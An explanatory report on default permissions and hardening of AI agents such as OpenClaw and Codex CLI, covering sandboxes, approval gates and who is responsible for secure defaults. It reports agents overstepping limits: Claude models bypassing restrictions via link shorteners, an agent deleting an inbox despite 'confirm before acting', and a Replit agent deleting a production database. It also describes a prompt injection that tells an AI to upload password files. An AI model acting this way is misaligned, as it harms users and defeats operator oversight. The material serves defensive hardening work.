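# Default permissions in open-source AI agents and hardening before regulated or high-stakes use

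## What an open-source agent is and where its permissions come from

An AI agent is software in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), reading a file or sending an email. The harness is the program that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions and carries out the actions the model requests.

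An agent that misunderstands a request can delete a folder or write to the wrong customer, whereas a chatbot would give a poor answer. The extent of the damage depends on the agent's access at the time, much of which comes with the installation. Default permissions are what an agent may do before anyone changes a setting. Hardening means removing access, exposure and features that the task does not need, and enforcing the limits outside the model. The operator is responsible for both, as the person or organisation that installs and configures the agent and answers for what it does.

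### OpenClaw, and what open source changes

The most widely documented open-source agent is OpenClaw. It takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and acts on the files, mail and calendars of the person running it. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, began it as a weekend project, and the first recorded change to its code dates from 25 November 2025. Less than three months later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site where users bookmark projects with stars. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, counted more than 360,000 stars by May 2026. In July the project became a non-profit foundation, and OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new installations a week, though this figure does not show how many stay in use.

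Version 2.0 followed at the end of August 2026, with work from 933 contributors. OpenClaw explained that the developers cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup so that people reach a first conversation faster and finish setting up by talking to the agent. A new operator may therefore have a working agent before seeing most of its settings. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026), the changes include new least-privilege controls, but users must still harden their own installations. Releases have continued, including OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, so any statement about a default needs a version or date.

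Open source means that anyone can inspect the code, alter it and run it on their own machine. Inspection helps attackers as well as defenders. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the source code, default configuration, log locations and tool names. The freedom to alter the code has led to many related projects. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 projects of this kind, including OpenClaw. They differ in how they isolate commands and whom they trust.

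Self-hosting matters most for permissions. A company that hosts an agent for its customers chooses the environment in which the agent runs and can correct a bad default for all of them at once. A self-hosted agent may have no vendor to do either, which leaves both to the operator. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* reports that OpenClaw's users are responsible for more of the infrastructure and security configuration than users of vendor-hosted systems such as ChatGPT Agent. Some OpenClaw users will not know that they have this responsibility.

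### From a message to an action

Pirch and colleagues follow an ordinary request through an agent of the OpenClaw type: "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." With the policy checks from OpenClaw's own documentation added, the sequence runs like this:

1. A message arrives. In OpenClaw it comes to the gateway, an always-running process that receives messages, applies policy and passes work to the agent. The gateway first checks whether this sender may talk to the agent at all. A timer or an automatic notice from another program can also start a run, so an agent may act at an hour when nobody has asked it for anything.
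2. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. It includes standing instructions, the chat history, stored memory (here, the town where the user lives) and descriptions of the available tools and skills. A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a task.
3. The model reads the context and generates the next step. If that step needs a tool, the output is a piece of structured text with the tool's name and its arguments, for example the weather service and the town. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
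4. The harness reads the request and applies its policy. OpenClaw removes forbidden tools from the set the model can use. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, an operator can also install a plugin that intercepts each call just before it runs. If one plugin blocks the call, no later plugin can unblock it.
5. The operating system carries out the call, or refuses it. For the forecast it opens a network connection; for the spreadsheet it writes a file.
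6. The harness appends the result to the context and the model generates again. With the forecast now in the context, the next request is for the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when it reaches a limit on steps or time, and the gateway then delivers the reply. OpenClaw's default time limit for a run is 48 hours.

The model only produces text. Other software either turns that text into an action or blocks it, so the model never accesses the disk or network directly. Limits that the harness or operating system enforces therefore hold whatever the model writes, which is why hardening concentrates on those two layers. The results of actions return to the model's context, which is a problem because the text of a web page ends up in the same place as the user's request. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested (OpenClaw, IronClaw,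 Nanobot and NemoClaw) mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context.

### The layers of permission

Permission to write that spreadsheet comes from several places, and different people may control them.

| Layer | What it decides | What the weather task needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system account | Which files and programs the agent's process can use | Write access to the spreadsheet's folder |
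| Harness policy | Which tools the model can call, and which calls wait for a person | The weather and file-writing tools on the permitted list |
| Sandbox, if the operator turns one on | Which files, processes and networks the agent's commands can reach | The same folder, visible from inside the sandbox |
| Connected accounts | What the agent can do at an outside service with the login or key it holds | A valid key for the weather service |
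| Network | Which outside addresses the machine can contact | An open route to the weather service |

An action succeeds only if every layer it passes through allows it. For example, a file write fails if the account has no rights to the folder, even if the harness permits file writing. A write from inside the sandbox also fails if the folder is outside it, even if the account has the rights. If an operator mistakenly allows an action in one layer, another layer can still block it.

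A permission rule restricts only the actions that pass through it. An operator who wants a read-only agent might forbid OpenClaw's file-writing tool but leave the shell tool available, and shell commands can also write files. According to OpenClaw's documentation, tool policy goes by the tool's name and does not examine what a permitted shell command does. The sandbox has a similar gap. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes an "elevated" mode as an escape hatch that lets shell commands run outside the sandbox.

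The layers also differ in strength. Pirch and colleagues compare the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which grants or refuses access to files regardless of what the user wants. A kernel runs separately from ordinary programs, which cannot change its rules. Many OpenClaw-style agents lack that separation because the code that handles the model's output, runs the tools, manages memory and opens files all runs at one level of trust. In all four agents tested, the check on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who gets control of that code may therefore get past the check too, but a restricted account or an outside firewall would still be in force.

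Operators often put rules such as "never delete files" in the text files that shape the agent's behaviour, and the model receives those rules as more context. The model usually follows them, but they are not a permission layer, because later text can override them and no other component enforces them.

The University of Texas at Austin lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* reduce every permission system to two questions: what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The agent's account, sandbox, connected accounts and network mostly determine what it can touch. An approval gate, which is a check enforced by the harness or another system, determines when it must ask by stopping an action until a person allows it.

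### Why an agent can usually do what its user can do

Desktop and server operating systems attach most permissions to accounts, and a program normally runs with the rights of whoever started it. If an accountant installs an agent from her everyday login, the operating system treats the agent's commands as hers, so the agent can open the same client files, browser data and saved keys that she can. On phones, by contrast, an Android or iOS app declares the permissions it wants, and the user grants them before the app can reach certain data.

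According to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agent by default inherits the privileges of the account that installs it. Unless the operator turns on sandboxing, the agent can reach any file on the computer that the account can reach, including the keys and login tokens that OpenClaw stores. Li and colleagues point out that skills and plugins in turn inherit the privileges of the agent that loads them. A skill written by a stranger can therefore end up with the user's access, even though the user never granted the stranger any.

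An agent also gets permissions from the accounts a user connects to it. Once a user links her mailbox, the agent can do anything there that the login token permits, including sending messages under her name if the token allows it. Restricting the agent's access to files doesn't limit this, because the mail provider controls access to the mailbox.

The agent inherits its operator's permissions by design. IMDA counts access to local files and systems among the reasons for OpenClaw's popularity, and a personal assistant that cannot open its user's calendar is of little use. OpenClaw's *Security* says the design assumes one trusted operator for each gateway. A trust boundary is the line inside which a system treats people, programs or data as trusted, and OpenClaw draws it around the operator and the agent together. This is a defensible choice for one person's assistant on a spare computer, but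 it fits badly where the operator's account also opens an employer's records. The operator can prevent the agent from inheriting those permissions by running it under a separate account with few rights. IMDA recommends this, along with logins created only for the agent.

### Least privilege, prompt injection and blast radius

Least privilege is the rule that a program or person holds only the access its task requires. A weather skill does not need access to private email, in an example from Pirch and colleagues, and a spreadsheet skill does not need an unrestricted shell. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A skill describes how to reach a goal, but the model picks the tool calls during the run, so the same skill can lead to different calls each time. An operator cannot tell from the description what access the skill will use, so the limits have to apply to the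 tools and to what each tool can reach.

Prompt injection is text in a message, web page or file that the model follows as an instruction even though the user never gave it. Suppose the page with the weather forecast also contains a line of white-on-white text telling any AI reader to upload the user's password file before continuing. The user sees only the forecast, but the model receives the hidden line in the same context as the real request and may act on it. Blocking unknown senders would not prevent this, because the user sent the only message.

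OpenClaw's guide advises operators to use the strongest current models for any agent with tools, since smaller and cheaper ones are easier to hijack. It calls protective wording in the model's instructions "soft guidance" and leaves hard enforcement to tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and lists of permitted senders. Pirch and colleagues are more pessimistic and treat the model as wholly untrusted, because they consider a model that reliably resists such attacks infeasible for the foreseeable future. The two positions lead operators to much the same practice, because a stronger model makes successful injections rarer but doesn't change what the agent can reach when one succeeds.

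That reach is called the blast radius, and it covers everything an agent could read, change or destroy if it made a mistake or an attacker took it over. In the weather page example, if the agent can contact only the weather service and write to one folder of spreadsheets, the hidden line can at worst spoil or expose what is in that folder. If the same agent runs under the accountant's everyday login with her mailbox connected, the same line puts client files, correspondence and saved passwords at risk. For this reason, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles, such as one for scheduling and another for coding, over a single agent with access to everything.

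### Attackers, errors and workarounds

An agent can do harm because somebody attacks it, because the model makes a mistake, or because the model works around a restriction to finish its task. A control that prevents one of these may not prevent another.

Attacks include prompt injection, malicious skills and direct orders from people who should not have had access to the agent. They need little sophistication. According to OpenClaw, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

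An agent can cause harm through model errors, without any attacker. Li and colleagues use the term "harmful misoperation" for cases where the agent turns a vague or partly observed goal into irreversible steps that the user did not intend. It may overwrite the wrong files, send a document to the wrong recipient, or misread a screen and start the wrong procedure. Long tasks with several dependent steps make such errors more likely. Because the agent uses the user's own valid access, a system that looks only for intruders will not detect these errors.

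In a workaround, the model understands the task correctly but meets a limit and takes another route. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Among other things, the models bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

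A list of permitted senders blocks strangers but does not stop the agent from misreading an instruction. An approval gate can catch a mistaken deletion if the person checks what the agent is about to delete. A limit on one tool is weak if the agent can reach the same resource through another, so the operator has to block access in a layer that both tools pass through. Least privilege helps in all these cases because the operating system refuses a forbidden write regardless of why the model requested it. It cannot prevent harm within the access the task needs, such as an email to the wrong client from a mailbox the agent is supposed to use.

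## What agents may do by default, and why

Someone who installs an agent and changes nothing accepts its developers' judgement about what it can access and when it must ask permission. These defaults vary widely. OpenClaw runs shell commands on the operator's own machine without asking first. Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source command-line coding agent, runs them in a sandbox with no network connection.

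### Seven agents compared

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems as of April 2026. The table combines their findings with newer documentation from OpenClaw (*Security trust model* and *The trust boundary*, both as of September 2026), OpenAI (*Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026) and Anthropic (*Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026*). "Not recorded" marks a default that Wang and colleagues do not give.

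| Agent and date | Command execution | Sandbox | Network access | Approval prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw 2.0, September 2026 (open source) | On the host machine, with the rights of the agent's account | Off | Whatever the host can reach | None for host commands | OpenClaw |
| Codex CLI, June 2026 (open source) | Automatic inside the working folder | On, enforced by the operating system | Off for commands | For edits outside the folder and for network use | OpenAI |
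| Gemini CLI, April 2026 (open source) | Restricted until the user approves | Available; default not recorded | Not recorded | Before every action | Wang and colleagues |
| Aider, April 2026 (open source) | No boundary recorded | None | No limit recorded | None recorded | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Code, August 2026 (proprietary) | After an automated check on Pro, Max and Team plans | Can be switched on | Limited to listed sites when the sandbox is on | Few in the new default mode | Anthropic; Wang and colleagues |
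| Copilot CLI, April 2026 (proprietary) | In folders the user has marked as trusted | Not recorded | Not recorded | For each command | Wang and colleagues |
| Cursor, April 2026 (proprietary) | Automatic for file edits, after approval for shell commands | Available; default not recorded | Not recorded | For shell commands | Wang and colleagues |

Two of the four open-source agents start with few limits and the other two start restricted, so an open-source agent does not have to be permissive by default.

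Codex CLI has the most carefully graded defaults in the table. OpenAI recommends a mode that lets the agent edit files and run commands freely in folders under version control, where the user can undo changes, and read-only access in all other folders. Even in the freer mode, the folder that holds the version history stays read-only, so the agent cannot easily destroy the record the user would need to undo a mistake. Web searches use OpenAI's own index instead of live pages, which reduces exposure to prompt injection.

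These protections depend on the machine. OpenAI warns that the Linux sandbox may not work inside a container (a packaged environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer) if the container's configuration blocks functions the sandbox needs. In that case, it advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex with its own sandbox off. If an operator turns off the sandbox without making sure the container provides strong isolation, the agent may have full access with only a weak container around it.

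Defaults also change quickly. In April, Claude Code prompted users for approval before running commands. Since 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier, a model that evaluates proposed actions, replaces most of these prompts. Anthropic did not change defaults managed by organisations, and users who had set their own default keep it unless they accept an offer to switch.

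A program that launches an agent can also change the agent's defaults. ClawBeat's *How to Lock Down Paperclip Before Your AI Agents Touch Real Work* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a test by the news site Implicator, reports that Paperclip, an open-source tool that coordinates several agents, launched Claude Code with its permission prompts disabled. The summary is thin evidence about Paperclip, but it is normal for the program that starts an agent to choose its settings. An operator therefore has to check the settings of the running agent, because the agent's documentation describes only what happens when a person starts it directly.

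### OpenClaw: restricted entry, broad action

OpenClaw's documentation seems to contradict itself. In July 2026, OpenClaw listed the default for host commands as security "full" and ask "off", so any command runs without a prompt. It called this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", and made sandboxing opt-in. It had documented the same default in May. Yet in October it wrote that the software "ships with conservative defaults" and told operators who keep them that they are "in good shape".

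Both descriptions are accurate, because they concern different permissions. The examples in the October text are all about who can get a message to the agent. On an ordinary installation, the gateway listens only on the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. On most chat channels, an unknown sender receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the operator approves the sender. In group chats, the operator has to list the permitted groups, and the agent usually responds only when someone mentions it by name. These defaults don't limit what the agent does once it has accepted a message.

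If a stranger sends the agent a WhatsApp message telling it to delete everything in the Documents folder, the stranger gets a pairing code and the message never reaches the model. If the operator sends the same message, the model will probably request the deletion command, and the harness immediately runs it with the rights of the operator's account. The sender check does not stop prompt injection. If the operator asks for a summary of an email that contains the same instruction, and the model follows that instruction, the harness runs the command in the same way.

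OpenClaw's guidance addresses this last case by ranking three principles: "identity first", then the scope in which the agent may act, then the model. Under the third, operators should assume an attacker can manipulate the model and limit the damage this can do. The defaults implement the identity principle well but do little to limit the damage from manipulation. OpenClaw's hardened example configuration, by contrast, denies shell commands and removes the file and automation tools, leaving an agent that can do little except exchange messages.

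Several other defaults are also broad. An agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and from one chat service to another. Any unsandboxed agent with tools can list, read, search and message the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts. The default limits on who can reach the agent also have exceptions. A few workplace chat channels trust every member of the workspace, and OpenClaw's container images listen for outside connections by default. An operator who uses a container to isolate the agent may therefore make the gateway easier to reach, unless they also set up authentication.

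These defaults follow from the trust model described earlier, in which the operator and the agent share one trust boundary. The model also determines what OpenClaw will fix. The project closes reports of prompt injection without action if the attack does not bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox. A default installation has no approval prompt or sandbox for an injected command to bypass, so the project would treat a successful attack as a result of the configuration, and the operator should not expect a patch.

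### What version 2.0 changed

The August release gave operators more ways to restrict an agent but kept the permissive defaults. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), the technical name for version 2.0, each session can now have read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. Only administrators can choose full access, and restrictions on a single turn can tighten the session's policy but never loosen it. Previously, operators who wanted different access for different jobs relied mainly on settings for a whole agent or the whole gateway.

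The protection is weaker than the list of modes suggests. On a personal installation the operator is the administrator, so reserving full access for administrators restricts nobody. Sessions that existed before the upgrade and have no permission mode keep their previous, gateway-wide settings. A week after the release, OpenClaw's trust model still listed running commands on the host without a prompt as the default for a trusted operator. TechSpot noted that sandboxing also remained off.

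*The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the installer now stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication, before changing anything on the machine. It starts by searching the computer for AI access the user already has, such as a signed-in ChatGPT or Claude account, an API key (a password that a program uses to reach a service) or a locally stored model. This saves the user from finding and pasting keys, and it gets an agent with broad powers running sooner.

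OpenClaw also expanded the group of users it trusts. In July it described its model as a personal assistant with a single user. By September it supported "a single operator or a mutually trusting team", and version 2.0 introduced shared sessions in which colleagues can watch, suggest or take part. OpenClaw says that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. The new team roles help people collaborate but do not isolate users from one another. A default that suits one person on one computer now applies to a group unless somebody changes it.

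OpenClaw had anticipated this problem. Version 2026.2.24, released in February, added an audit check for signs of shared use (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw advised groups to sandbox every session, confine file access to the workspace, reduce the set of tools, and keep personal accounts off the shared machine. This advice is close to the opposite of the default, and operators have to run the audit to learn of it.

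### How far the survey's findings hold

Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins alongside the 21 agent systems. They sort default stances into four groups. An open default allows every action until the user restricts it, and a closed default denies actions until the user permits them. A partial default allows common actions and asks about dangerous ones. A tiered default is strict in one layer of the system and loose in another. They classify Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI as closed, Claude Code and Cursor as partial, and Aider as open.

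The survey found that 15 of the 21 systems offer some form of approval at the moment of action and 16 let users configure the agent's scope. These figures count features that exist, whether or not they are on. OpenClaw is among the systems with approvals, but its default settings never prompt the operator to approve a host command. The open group also mixes shipped defaults with optional modes, since it includes Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode and Cursor's Auto-Run, which users switch on themselves.

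The classification of OpenClaw as tiered is harder to accept. Wang and colleagues chose it because they say OpenClaw denies by default at the agent layer and allows tools inside the sandbox. But according to the project's documentation, a fresh installation runs host commands without a prompt and has no active sandbox. The survey relied on public material, and for OpenClaw it cites another academic security analysis, published in March, which also proposed a defence framework. One researcher classified most of the systems, and a second did spot checks.

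Part of the disagreement may arise because the survey describes an older version of OpenClaw, or a setup that an operator had configured. OpenClaw's July documentation warns operators not to assume that commands "still" go to the sandbox when no location is chosen, because the setting "now defaults to auto", which means the host when the sandbox is off. For any version since May 2026, the documentation shows that OpenClaw belongs with the open defaults for command execution. It is tiered only in that its defaults are strict about entry but not about action.

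Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that open defaults are "the source of every public incident in our corpus". They describe only one incident, from July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business depends on. Their explanations of the cause are inconsistent. They attribute the deletion to the open default in one passage and to an over-broad sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work in another. In a third, they present it as an example of permissions that accumulated over time. If permissions accumulated, a stricter default would have delayed the accident but might not have prevented it.

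A public incident from February 2026 tests the claim further. Willison quoted a user who had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete mail from her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer. Her instruction was only text in the model's context, and no approval gate enforced it. The survey classifies OpenClaw as a tiered system. If that is correct, the incident did not come from an open default and counts against the claim. If OpenClaw was open, the incident supports the claim but the classification is wrong. However, the survey's claim covers only its own sample, and the paper does not say whether this incident was in it.

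Other incidents happened with restrictions already in force. In the evaluations that Anthropic described in October 2026, Claude models worked around limits on their tools, and switching from an open to a closed default would not have fully prevented this. The survey also doesn't count incidents or measure how much people use each kind of agent, so it cannot show that open defaults raise the rate of accidents. The evidence does support a narrower claim about the inbox case. The default provided no working approval gate, and one would have given the user a chance to refuse before the first deletion.

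### The case for permissive defaults, and the replies

The simplest reason developers give for shipping agents with broad access is that an assistant needs access to be useful. In its announcement of version 2.0, OpenClaw gave the example of a user whose brother messages to ask which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find out and answer him, and "the Claw just does it." To do this, the agent must read the brother's message, search the mailbox for the receipt, and reply through another service. If it asked for approval at each step, the user might as well do the task by hand. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher, told Fortune (2026) that more access makes such systems "more fun and interesting" but also more dangerous, and called this the fundamental tension in them.

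Codex CLI shows that an agent can be useful on first run while confined to a sandbox, where it edits files and runs programs without constant questions. But a coding agent is easier to confine than a personal assistant. Most programming happens in one folder, which gives the developer a natural place to draw the boundary. A personal assistant has no such folder, because its work consists of moving information between mail, calendars, files and chats. A closed default would therefore limit OpenClaw's users more than Codex's, though they could still do some useful tasks. Watching a mailbox for school emails and forwarding the important ones, another of OpenClaw's examples, needs only one inbox and one outgoing channel, and no shell.

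OpenClaw justifies its default permissions mainly by assuming a single trusted user. If the operator owns the machine and is the only person who can instruct the agent, asking her to approve commands protects her from her own actions. OpenClaw describes full access as "the chosen default for trusted personal-assistant setups" and advises operators to tighten it only when their threat model, the list of attacks they expect, calls for it. It also says that approvals are guardrails for the operator's intentions and do not isolate hostile users, because the system cannot foresee everything a permitted command may load and run.

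The weakness is that trusting a person does not justify trusting what that person reads, and even a single user's inbox is full of text from strangers. The advice to tighten settings when the threat model requires it also assumes the operator has one. Fortune's report notes that most average users are unlikely to fully understand the security problems. Those users are also the least likely to change a default.

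Wang and colleagues estimate that a single coding task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of approval requests in Claude Code, and they argue that users turn into "OK-button machines". Anthropic presents auto mode as a way to eliminate prompts. If people approve everything, frequent prompts slow the work and add little safety, though how badly attention declines has to be judged from the evidence on human approval.

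This argument supports reducing frequent prompts, but it is a weak case against limits in general. A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts because the harness doesn't need to request approval for actions confined to it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. Codex also runs sandboxed actions without approval and prompts the user mainly when a command needs access outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's default settings remove the prompts without adding a sandbox.

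Sandboxes also have drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges in its advice on containers that its sandbox fails on some machines. OpenClaw's standard container sandbox has no network connection, so a command that downloads a file or queries a website will fail until the operator changes the configuration. New users may mistake this for a fault in the agent, and some people may respond by turning the sandbox off entirely. Wang and colleagues observe that users of closed systems often loosen an agent's permissions and forget they have done so, and that they rarely tighten them again.

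That observation weakens the case for closed defaults but doesn't reverse it. An operator who starts with permissions closed and opens them as tasks fail learns, one at a time, which permissions the work needs. Starting with them open doesn't provide this information, because no task fails for lack of permission. The information is worth the failed tasks when the operator's account can access other people's records.

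### Whether the developer or the deployer should do the work

OpenClaw's position is that an enterprise setup "requires explicit configuration", which the operator must supply. Critics can answer that the project could choose a safer default once for everybody, whereas millions of operators must each find and fix a permissive one. The two sides disagree about who should do this work and who is at fault when nobody does it.

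The broadest attempt to divide the responsibility is the 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. In a companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) assign duties under the heading of least privilege. Developers should tie permissions to the current task instead of to the agent as a whole, define prohibited actions, and build in checks before each tool runs. Deployers, called operators here, should adapt those permissions to their setting, decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and make sure the agent does not have excessive access to its host. Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments.

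OpenClaw leaves isolation off. The companion report says that whoever controls the product surface should enforce isolation, which means the developer if the product is its own, and otherwise the deployer and the cloud platform. This rule works for a hosted service but is ambiguous for self-hosted software, because the OpenClaw project writes the program while the operator controls the machine, the accounts and the settings. Bengio and colleagues only partly resolve this. They say that with open-source distribution the responsibility "partly shifts to the deployer", and they want governance frameworks to examine deployers as closely as developers.

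Much of the guidance that Bengio and colleagues cite already tends to place responsibility on deployers. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tells deployers to enforce least privilege and not to run agents with administrator rights. Huawei Cloud recommends running OpenClaw in an isolated private network and cautions deployers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Tencent Cloud ask deployers to establish a security baseline before they start. By contrast, the general agent framework from Singapore's IMDA calls on developers to limit the tools available to each agent. None of this guidance is binding, and Bengio and colleagues describe their own findings as exploratory. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will place a rare legal duty on makers by requiring secure default settings in commercial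 products.

Developers of open-source agents can set safe defaults without controlling what users do afterwards. The argument for shifting the burden away from developers is that they cannot enforce anything on someone else's machine and that anyone can edit open-source code, but a default is useful without being enforced. Codex CLI is also open source, and OpenAI ships it with the sandbox on. Users can switch the sandbox off with one option, which OpenAI gave a name that begins with "dangerously". Similarly, OpenClaw's own installer will not expose an unauthenticated gateway. Developers are better placed to set defaults because one decision reaches every new installation.

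The developer cannot know what the agent will find on the machine. A write permission that is harmless in a folder of holiday photographs can lead to a reportable breach in a folder of patient records. Only the operator knows what the folders hold, so even with a strict default, the operator must still decide which folders, accounts and addresses the task needs. In OpenClaw's default configuration, the operator also has to turn on the sandbox and the approvals.

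## Running commands on the host or in a sandbox

Suppose the operator of a new OpenClaw installation asks her agent how many PDF files are in her Downloads folder. The model will probably issue a shell command that lists the folder's contents. This command changes nothing, but it is subject to the same settings as a command that deletes files, so it is a safe way to see what each setting does.

### One command with the default settings

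OpenClaw first selects which tools to offer the model. It starts with a tool profile, a preset group of permitted tools, and removes any that are on a deny list. New local installations have the "coding" profile, which includes the shell and file tools, and an empty deny list. The model therefore has the shell tool and can request the listing.

OpenClaw then runs the command in the configured location, which is "auto" by default. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, "auto" means the sandbox if one is running and otherwise the gateway's host machine. Sandbox mode is off after installation, so the command runs on the host.

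Two more settings control whether the command may run there. Execution security can block all commands, permit only those on a list, or permit all of them. Approval mode can require a person to confirm every command, only commands missing from the list, or none. With the defaults described earlier, OpenClaw permits all commands and requires no confirmation.

The command starts in the agent's workspace, a folder set aside for its work, but the workspace doesn't confine it. It can list Downloads or any other folder open to the operator's account. It can run for up to 30 minutes before OpenClaw stops it. The file names go back to the model, which counts the PDFs.

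Some checks remain active even with these settings. For example, OpenClaw does not let a request change the list of folders in which the system looks for programs, because an attacker could use that change to run a malicious program in place of a familiar one. Such checks help ensure that the requested command is the one that runs, but they do not assess what the command does.

### The same command under the hardened baseline

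As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* has a configuration that operators can copy. Part of it restricts who can reach the agent. The table covers the settings that affect commands and files.

| Setting | What it controls | New installation | Hardened baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool profile (`tools.profile`) | The starting set of tools | "coding" | "messaging" |
| Deny list (`tools.deny`) | Tools removed from that set | Empty | Shell, file, scheduling and gateway tools; starting or messaging other sessions |
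| Workspace-only files (`tools.fs.workspaceOnly`) | Whether file tools can leave the workspace | Off | On |
| Execution security (`tools.exec.security`) | Which commands may run | "full" | "deny" |
| Approval mode (`tools.exec.ask`) | When a person must approve a command | "off" | "always" |
| Elevated mode (`tools.elevated.enabled`) | Whether commands may leave the sandbox | No effect while the sandbox is off | Disabled |
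| Sandbox mode (`agents.defaults.sandbox.mode`) | Whether commands run in a sandbox | "off" | Not set, so still off |

Under the baseline, the agent has no way to look in the Downloads folder, because the deny list removes the shell tool before it reaches the model. OpenClaw gives denials priority over permissions, so a chat command cannot restore the tool.

Several of the other settings have no effect at first because the shell and file tools they restrict are gone. They apply once the operator starts restoring tools for trusted agents, as OpenClaw suggests. Execution security still blocks a restored shell tool's commands until she changes that setting too, and the workspace limit keeps restored file tools from reaching anything outside the workspace.

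The baseline has no such second barrier for the sandbox. Once the operator restores the shell and permits its commands, those commands run on the host with her account's rights, as before. The baseline makes the agent safer by removing abilities, so an operator whose task needs the shell must add isolation herself.

The same OpenClaw page also has a shorter "secure baseline", which contains only gateway and chat settings. If an operator copies it by mistake, the command settings stay the same, and the listing still runs on the host without a prompt.

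Even under the full baseline, an agent may still be able to read files or run commands through a connected Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers agents extra tools through a shared standard. The "messaging" profile also permits tools from any MCP servers the operator has configured, and the baseline's deny list does not cover them.

### The same command in a sandbox

If the operator keeps the shell tool and sets sandbox mode to "all", OpenClaw runs shell commands in a container, which is a Docker container by default. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (July 2026), the container by default has no network access, read-only system files and none of the special privileges Linux can grant a process. It also has its own empty workspace and cannot access the agent's usual one.

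The listing command now runs but finds no Downloads folder. To make it work, the operator has to mount the folder, making it visible inside the container. OpenClaw blocks mounts from outside the workspace unless she sets an override whose name begins with "dangerously", and it makes a mount writable if she does not specify a mode. It is safer to copy the PDFs into the agent's workspace and give the sandbox read-only access to that workspace.

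Other jobs need larger exceptions. Installing a software package inside the container requires a network connection, a writable system and administrator rights within the container, which together undo much of the default protection. The operator can avoid these exceptions by building a container image (the template from which the container starts) that already includes the software, though this takes more work at the start.

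### Settings that are weaker than they look

OpenClaw has separate settings for configuring the sandbox and for turning it on. An operator can cut off the container's network and make its files read-only while leaving sandbox mode "off". Commands with the default "auto" location then run on the host, where none of those restrictions apply, and commands that explicitly request the sandbox fail. OpenClaw's security audit command checks the configuration for this mismatch.

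The "non-main" sandbox mode can mislead operators in a similar way. It puts group chats and other secondary sessions in containers but leaves the agent's main session on the host. If an operator uses the main session to summarise emails from strangers, a command injected through one of those emails runs on the host.

Denying the file tools does not stop an agent from writing files if it can still run shell commands. OpenClaw also has a separate tool for patching several files at once, which stays available if an operator denies only the "write" tool. For a read-only agent, OpenClaw recommends denying the shell group as well as the tools that change files, unless the sandbox or the host enforces read-only access.

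It is unclear whether the patching tool can write outside the workspace by default. OpenClaw's October documentation says it cannot, but OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, from November, says it can. An operator who needs writes confined to the workspace should set that limit explicitly.

If a list of permitted commands includes Python, the agent can write a Python program that does almost anything the account allows. OpenClaw can require a review or approval for code typed directly into a command like Python, but this option is off by default. OpenClaw also warns operators against treating programming languages as "safe" commands that need no entry on the list.

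In a full-access session, an agent can ask OpenClaw to install a plugin or configure a service, and OpenClaw may apply the change without human approval. According to OpenClaw's November documentation, this can let code run on the host even when the operator has denied the shell and file tools. Setting `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to false requires a person to approve these changes.

OpenClaw's elevated mode is designed to let commands run outside the sandbox, though it cannot restore a denied shell tool. Claude Code has a related setting that lets users choose whether commands that fail in its sandbox can run outside it. With either option, a command that is incompatible with the sandbox can end up running without isolation. OpenClaw administrators can prevent this by giving users a role that requires the sandbox. Sessions created under that role cannot use elevated mode, and their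 commands do not run if the sandbox fails to start.

### Kinds of isolation

A program reads files and opens network connections by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. The kinds of isolation differ mainly in which of these requests reach the host's kernel and which ones that kernel refuses.

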